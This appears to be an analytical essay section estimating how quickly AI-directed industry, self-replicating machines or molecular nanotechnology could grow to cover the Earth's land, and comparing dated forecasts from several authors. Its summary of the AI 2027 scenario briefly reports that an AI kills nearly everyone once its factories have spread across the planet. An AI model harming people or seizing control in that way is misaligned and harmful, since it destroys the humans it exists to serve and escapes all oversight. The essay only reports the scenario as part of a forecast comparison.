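
A sceptic in the same discussion thought that designing such organisms would take vastly superhuman knowledge of biology and might be impossible even then. Whether AI could gain that knowledge quickly depends on how far simulation can replace experiments, as the last section discussed. Biological robots are argued to be physically possible because each ability they need exists somewhere in nature, but we don't know how much speed would be lost in combining those abilities.

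### Whether evolution sets a limit

Davidson and Hadshar originally described the doubling times of animals as an upper bound on how fast machines could multiply. A commenter objected that this was like treating a cheetah as the upper limit on how fast a robot could run. If evolution has produced something that doubles in days, a good engineer should be able to at least match it, so animals should set a lower bound on the possible speed. One co-author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong but didn't accept "lower bound" either, because fruit flies can't rebuild an economy.

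*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the lower-bound argument at length. Evolution is slow: a mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. It also can't plan several changes at once if each is useless without the others. For example, the nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat passed close to the heart in the giraffe's fish ancestors, so it now runs down the neck and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. Freely turning wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale.

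Evolution also builds mostly with proteins. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. This weakness helps proteins evolve, because it makes a small mutation more likely to change a protein slightly than to ruin it. An engineer who can plan ahead doesn't need that flexibility and could use stronger materials.

These are good reasons to think that animals are far from the best possible machines, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a machine could copy itself. A badly routed nerve barely affects how many calves a giraffe has, so selection does little to correct it. But bacteria that divide faster than their neighbours soon outnumber them, so the speed of reproduction in good conditions is one of the traits under the strongest selection, at least in microbes.

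Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so a machine that does what a fruit fly does can double that fast too. A machine that has to do more, such as make steel and computer chips, might double faster than a fly because of better materials and planning, or slower because of its extra parts.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

The most ambitious way to outdo evolution is to build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. The engineer Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) made the technical case for this. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random and react where they can. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen point and press it into place, a process called mechanosynthesis. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells, show that molecular machines can follow instructions. Drexler's machines would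 be stiffer and could work with materials such as diamond.

He expects programmable factories, the size of a desktop or larger, that would use common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports him as saying that the idea doesn't include a "universal assembler", the popular image of a machine that can make anything.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, technology of the kind Drexler describes would allow tiny factories that double every hour on sunlight and air. A simple energy calculation shows that this isn't absurd. A layer of diamond one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre. Extracting that much carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 0.12 MJ. If the layer could produce 40 watts per square metre, as Binder's film does, it would produce that much energy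 in about 48 minutes.

According to the same supplement, Robert Freitas, a researcher who extended Drexler's work, calculated that micron-sized replicators could black out the sky in less than three days. Hourly doubling gives a similar time. Starting from one gram, the replicators would cover all the Earth's land to a depth of one micron after about 49 doublings, or two days.

But growth at that speed would end there, because a second layer would lie in the shade of the first. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes and would cover the Earth about a millimetre deep, as thick as a thousand such layers. Replicators with that much mass would have to share the sunlight that reaches the top layer and shed their heat through the same surface. Small machines can therefore double quickly only while they stay spread out.

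The best-known chemical objection came from Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate. He argued that a machine would need many tiny "fingers" around the reacting atoms to control a reaction completely, and that these fingers, being made of atoms too, would be too thick to fit and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange of letters between the two, that such fingers "solve no problems and thus appear in no proposals". His machines would guide whole molecules into position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry.

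Drexler's reply defeats the objection as Smalley stated it, since ribosomes build proteins without fingers on every atom, but it doesn't show that similar control is possible for diamond. Another objection is that a machine as stiff as diamond would lose the flexibility that makes enzymes selective. Enzymes have to bend to grip a molecule and release it, and most depend on water, which dissolves ions and helps many reactions along. Drexler's approach would have to get selectivity from exact positioning instead, and only experiments can show for how many reactions that works.

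Such machines might also work only in a cold vacuum. One participant in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* argues that devices with this limitation would have almost no economic importance. Another answers that they would still have important uses and that most nanotechnology will probably work at room temperature. The limitation would matter less for a factory, which can keep a vacuum inside its walls as chip plants already do, but it would rule out replicators that have to grow in the open air. Walls and pumps also add weight, which lengthens the payback time, so a sealed factory couldn't copy itself as fast as a bare micron-thick film.

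Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to put the theory into practice through their Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and aimed to build diamond structures by mechanosynthesis. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review that describes the project, warns that matter behaves so differently at this scale that the obstacles may be insurmountable in practice.

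Those obstacles remained in 2025 and 2026. Physicists have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, but there is no public record of a machine that builds general-purpose parts this way, let alone one that copies itself. Even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superhuman AI will succeed, describes large unsolved engineering challenges. Binder left the technology out of his 2026 energy calculation as too speculative.

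*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, whose author admits to knowing little physics, argues that even if Drexler's own designs fail, there are so many possible designs that another probably has the same practical effects. That is a fair warning against dismissing the whole idea because one design has a flaw. But the number of designs gives no reason to expect hourly doubling in particular, because they all have to obey the same limits on energy.

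Those limits tighten once the machines have to supply an industry. A power line made atom by atom still has electrical resistance, and a perfect battery can't hold more energy than its chemical bonds allow. Even if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum to make, Binder's grid with a 1,000-kilometre line and storage would need 3.4 days to generate the energy used directly to make it. If the factories added to that in the same proportion as before, the grid would double in about six days, before any construction delays. Binder expects such a system to take weeks to double, but his own minimum figures seem to allow a doubling time closer to one week.

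A molecular industry could double faster if it used solar power where it was collected and worked only by day. The thickness of the solar film would then limit how fast it could double, and Binder can't rule out, on energy grounds, doubling times of several days. The industry would have to make everything it needed on the spot from elements in the local air, water and soil.

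## Timetables and published forecasts under each view

If human-level AI arrived today, industry using present methods could cover the Earth's land with solar panels in about 14 years. Industry that improved as it grew might take about five. The fastest power system in Binder's energy calculations could do it in about a year, but engineers would first have to invent that system.

These timetables are new calculations that apply the timing formula to the growth rates and doubling counts from earlier sections, assuming that nothing interrupts the growth. None of the forecasters has published them.

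### Copying present methods

In Binder's build-out model, energy production takes about four years to double and two more to double again. That leaves 6.4 of the 8.4 doublings needed to cover the land. If plants run around the clock and people reinvest everything, each takes 1.2 years, so the total is

4 + 2 + 6.4 × 1.2 ≈ 14 years

After six years the world would produce 72 TW, only about 1% of what the covered land could supply. Half the land would still have no panels 1.2 years before all of it was covered. Observers in the early years would see a very fast industrial boom but little sign that it would soon cover the planet.

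The 14-year figure is too optimistic, because doubling every 1.2 years depends on fossil fuels and cheap oil would run out during the second doubling. The table changes only what comes after the first six years.

| Industry after the first six years | Doubling time | Time to cover the land |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods and fuels, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 14 years |
| Solar power with batteries, everything reinvested | 21 months | 17 years |
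| Present fuels, with consumption | 2.2 years | 20 years |
| Solar power with consumption | 3.5 years | 28 years |
| Production redesigned for robots, solar power, with consumption | 12 to 27 months | 12 to 20 years |

The last row uses the growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, slowed for solar power and consumption as in section four. It suggests that 14 years is still a reasonable central figure, though partly by luck, because the speedup from redesign cancels the delays that the first row leaves out.

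How much people consume affects this timetable most. Solar power alone adds about three years and consumption alone adds six, but together they add nearly 15. The combined delay is longer because the formula behind these rates subtracts a fixed amount from growth for people's impatience, which adds more time when growth is already slow. Consumption would probably slow growth in the first six years too, because *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* holds consumption at today's level while industry expands. If people reinvested at most 30% of output, the first two doublings would take about eight and a half years.

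The choice of target has a smaller effect. Covering a tenth of the land instead of all of it would save four years in the first row.

The first row roughly agrees with another of Binder's estimates. Binder thinks that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. In the first row, energy production passes ten times its present level after seven or eight years. To raise living standards, industry would then have to switch from making machines to making houses and other things that people want.

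### Industry that improves as it grows

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar graph their three stages of industrial growth without dates. A forum commenter pointed out that the horizontal axis is labeled only "Time" and asked one of the two to add dates.

Their estimates are enough for a rough answer: about 30 doublings in the number of robots, with the first taking about a year and growth becoming twice as fast after every one to five. If growth becomes twice as fast after every m doublings, then n doublings take

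T × (1 − 2^(−n/m)) / (1 − 2^(−1/m))

years, where T is the length of the first doubling in years.

| Growth becomes twice as fast after every | 30 doublings | 30 doublings, none shorter than 16 days | 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 doublings | 4.8 years | 5.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 5 doublings | 7.6 years | 7.7 years | 5.3 years |

The minimum in the third column is the 16 days that Binder calculates for his solar grid. Davidson and MacAskill argue for weekly doubling times in Forethought's podcast, but a minimum of one week would bring the middle case forward by only about four months.

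Using the 8.4 doublings of energy production instead of the 30 doublings of robots shortens the middle case by less than a year. The rate of improvement matters much more, since varying it changes the time required from two years to nearly eight.

The length of the first doubling matters almost as much, because every figure in the second and fourth columns scales with it. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high. If the first doubling of robots also took two years, the middle case would take about ten years instead of five.

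Most of the gap between these timetables and the 14 years for present methods comes from their starting point rather than from better technology. Suppose energy production first takes six years to double twice, as in Binder's model. The next doubling takes 1.2 years, and after that growth becomes twice as fast every three doublings. Covering the land then takes about ten and a half years. Better technology saves only about three years, and skipping the slow build-out saves the other six or so.

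Robot numbers might well double in a year at the start, but doubling the world's power stations that fast would be much harder. If AI improves gradually, ten years therefore seems a better estimate than five, unless AI finds a much quicker way to build power supplies at the outset.

Forethought thinks AI-directed workers could raise output tenfold within a few years. That would be 3.3 of the 8.4 doublings, but it would do little for power stations, which are limited more by equipment than by labour.

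### The fastest industry that physics allows

At 16 days per doubling, going from today's 18 TW to 6 PW would take 8.4 doublings, or about 135 days. This assumes that the world already has 18 TW of the new solar film and the factories that make it.

A more realistic start would be about 25 square kilometres of film, enough to supply one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts). Growing from there to 6 PW takes 22.5 doublings, or about a year. Starting with ten times as much film would save 53 days.

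Mistakes in the energy estimates could matter more. If building the grid and its factories took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, the doubling time would be 81 days and the 22.5 doublings would take five years.

But the largest uncertainty is how long it would take to invent the film, the batteries and the very light factories. Binder's design allows for decades of engineering progress, so suppose it needs 30 years at today's pace. The table adds one year for growth from the first gigawatt.

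| Speed of industrial research compared with today | Time for invention | Total time to cover the land |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 11 months | about 2 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years |
| 4 times | 7.5 years | 8.5 years |
| 2 times | 15 years | 16 years |

Three of these speeds are the limits from section six, which assume unlimited thinking but a fixed amount of experimental work. At the tenfold speed, a century of progress takes a decade. If research only doubled in speed, inventing the film would take longer than covering the land by present methods.

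These totals also assume that everything else industry needs can multiply as fast as the film. If energy became free but other machinery stayed as it is, industry would double about every five and a half months. At that rate, 8.4 doublings of today's industry would take nearly four years, even if invention and construction took no time.

### Whether better AI or more industry comes first

If AI stopped improving on the available chips, improving it further would take more chips and more power to run them, and industry would have to grow first to supply both. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 1,000-fold in seven and a half years. If used for training, that increase would be roughly enough for a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

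By then, present methods would have raised energy production nearly tenfold, and the remaining doublings, about five, would take another six years at the same pace. Even if the jump ended the plateau, better AI could bring the date forward by at most those six years, minus the time it needed to invent a faster method.

The forum commenter who proposed building robots out of fruit flies argues that a software intelligence explosion would make AI vastly superhuman on existing chips. Such AI would have little need for human workers or ordinary robots, and could go straight to engineered organisms or molecular machines. Industry might therefore start growing later but cover the planet sooner.

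Suppose superhuman AI spends five years on research and then starts with one gigawatt of the new film. By then, a plateaued AI copying present methods would have nearly tripled energy production, while the superhuman AI would have almost no industry. A year later, the superhuman AI could have covered the land, when the plateaued AI would only just have finished its second doubling.

A co-author of Forethought's note accepted that AI might skip the robot stage. Another participant doubted that existing chips could run such a capable system. If the right algorithms needed a different kind of chip, factories would first have to make huge numbers of those chips, so industry would again have to expand before AI could get much better.

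The case for skipping robots altogether seems weak even if AI becomes superhuman on today's chips. Robots could build the laboratories and test equipment that AI needs for its experiments, so they would be worth making while research continues. The commenter allows for ordinary industry to expand first for some months to two years, perhaps because people had asked for it. The case for skipping robots would be stronger if AI could do nearly all its design work by simulation.

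Forethought expects software to move first for more practical reasons. A company that trains a capable AI can immediately run millions of copies, while Davidson and Hadshar expect that even perfect humanoid robots would take years to reach production in the millions. This order doesn't require AI to become vastly superhuman before robots spread. Human-level AI could start the factories while software research continued, and the factories would later supply that research with chips.

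### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the scenario with the most detailed dates. It starts with a software explosion, but its robots remain ordinary. In March 2027 an AI can do the work of the best programmers in AI research. By December an AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The physical economy changes more slowly. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive most regulations. Displaced workers build factories by following instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month.

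The zones would double in size in about a year on their own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster. In the version of the story where the AI race continues, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Factories and solar panels then spread over prairies and icecaps for about three months before the AI kills nearly everyone. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tonnes of material into space, more than the weight of everything people have ever built.

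The scenario's robot numbers for 2028 are extremely optimistic but not absurd. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and Epoch AI thought makers could produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. The scenario reaches that range more than a year earlier, with help from superhuman AI and governments in an arms race.

The growth that follows is harder to accept. If solar film like Binder's covered a tenth of the ocean, it would supply about 1.4 PW, which is 6.3 doublings above today's power use. To fit those doublings into the 20 months from mid-2028 to early 2030, power supply would have to double about every three months. Yet in the scenario, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30-fold). An economy that now doubles every 20 years would then double every seven or eight months.

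Both speeds could be right if the ocean factories were widely spaced or made products worth little money. Otherwise, industry would have to grow more than twice as fast as the stated speed-up implies.

For the early stage, the paper compares the robot economy to a car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is only a loose guide, because a tonne of cars is much easier to make than a tonne of precise machine tools. For later stages, the paper mentions plants and insects that double in weeks, and possibly an engineered alga that could double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months.

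The two-month figure is about right if nothing slows growth. A single algal cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would need about 95 doublings, or 48 days, to cover the oceans at 100 grams per square metre. But algae in the open sea usually run short of nutrients such as nitrogen and iron long before that, so this version would need its own supply.

The authors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, so that year of progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. At the slow end, AI wouldn't surpass people at everything until about the end of 2031, and the robots would reach the oceans in early 2034. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published the scenario, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

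*A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a slower path. It calls 2028 to 2030 the "1% AI economy", when household robots are about as reliable and widely used as Waymo's driverless taxis were in 2025. Waymo then operated commercially in a few cities, so robot production at this stage would be far below a million a month. In the story, China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots but five times behind in capital and computing power. An industrial explosion needs all of these, so both countries would be slowed if they couldn't trade.

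### Other forecasts and what they assume

Most of the other figures describe how fast industry could grow under certain conditions. If energy production doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model, industry would cover the land in about 12 and a half years. But his model measures economic value, and energy production could grow much more slowly.

Binder's 14-year timetable assumes that technology stands still, so it is an estimate of what present methods could achieve rather than a forecast. The summary of Moorhouse's July 2026 podcast interview with him mentions "roughly annual doubling, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". His own tables don't support a claim that strong. Combining his pessimistic cases, as in section four, gives a doubling time of nearly eight years, and covering the land at that rate would take more than half a century.

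Shulman falls between the two camps, because he expected the number of robots eventually to double in months with roughly familiar technology. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to billions or trillions of AI ones should visibly change the world, just as human ancestors changed the living world. This is a good reason to expect some large effect, but it doesn't give a doubling time.

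MacAskill and Moorhouse come closer to a forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They think AI will probably match human researchers' total output within two decades, and possibly within one. They consider a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not, as long as companies keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down. They are less definite about industrial output, which they say could double every few years or even months. At its peak it could double every few days or weeks, but they say they can't be sure of the peak rate.

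On Epoch AI's podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman argue from current trends that people should expect a "wild" world in 2040 by default. The forecast's implications for industry depend on when human-level AI arrives. Present methods could raise energy production about 40-fold by 2040 if human-level AI arrived in 2030, but less than threefold if it arrived in 2035.

| Source | Date | Speed of industrial growth | Main conditions | Kind of claim |
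|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 1998 or 2001 | Doubles every 18 months | Computers do all jobs and keep getting cheaper | Result of an economic model |
| Shulman | 2023 | Robots eventually double in months | AI can direct physical work | Personal judgement |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | March 2025 | Doubles in years or months, later perhaps in days or weeks | AI replaces human researchers and companies keep scaling it up | Forecast of faster research, with possible rates for industry |
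| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Doubles in a year or less from 2028 | Superhuman AI by December 2027 and an arms race | Dated scenario |
| Forethought | May 2025 | First doubling in about a year, later ones in days or weeks | Machines do all physical work | Tentative estimate |
| Binder | 2026 | Energy doubles in four years, then two, then about every year | Human-level AI and no new technology | Calculation of what is possible |

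The later sources in both camps agree fairly closely that an automated economy could at first double in about a year. The camps differ mainly over how long industry takes to reach that speed and whether it then keeps accelerating.

These sources share people and ideas beyond the link between Binder and Forethought, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence. Moorhouse gave Davidson and Hadshar feedback and co-wrote another paper in the table. *AI 2027* basically agrees with that paper's treatment of industry and recommends it to readers.

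Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold neither view, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even after it works. Their forecast and Acemoglu's forecast of small gains don't directly contradict Binder's calculation, which starts when AI can do all the work. Someone could accept all three by expecting human-level AI to arrive late and spread slowly.

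### How much the date of human-level AI matters

The table shows roughly when industry would cover the Earth's land if human-level AI arrived at the start of 2030, 2040 or 2050.

| Timetable | AI in 2030 | AI in 2040 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest physically possible, after three years of invention | 2034 | 2044 | 2054 |
| Gradual improvement, middle case with a 16-day minimum | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
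| Present methods, everything reinvested | 2044 | 2054 | 2064 |
| Present methods, solar power with consumption | 2058 | 2068 | 2078 |

The dates in the first three rows span 30 years, from 2034 to 2064. Differences in the date of human-level AI account for 20 of those years, and differences in the speed of industry account for the other 10. To improve forecasts for these cases, a forecaster would do well to study AI progress before factories.

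The last row complicates that advice because, for any given date of human-level AI, it gives a date 24 years later than the first row does. Whether people consume or reinvest what their machines make could therefore affect this date as much as whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Yet forecasts of saving and investment get far less attention than forecasts of human-level AI.

The date when AI matches human researchers also explains most of the gap between some published forecasts. *AI 2027* has robots filling large parts of the ocean by early 2030. If AI matched human researchers only in early 2045, at the end of the two decades in which MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely to happen, gradual improvement would bring industry to planetary scale around 2050. The later arrival of AI accounts for about 17 of the 20 years between early 2030 and 2050.

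Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AI will arrive. That is fair if adoption takes only a few years, but if it takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, it would be as large a source of uncertainty as the arrival of AI.

Adding a fixed number of years to the date of human-level AI probably overstates how much a late arrival would delay industry covering the land, because other technology would keep improving in the meantime. Under the cost projections in section four, solar-powered industry would double about every 22 months at 2023 costs and every 17 months at 2035 costs. The faster doubling would save about three years over the last 6.4 doublings, so if human-level AI arrived 12 years later, industry would cover the land about nine years later.
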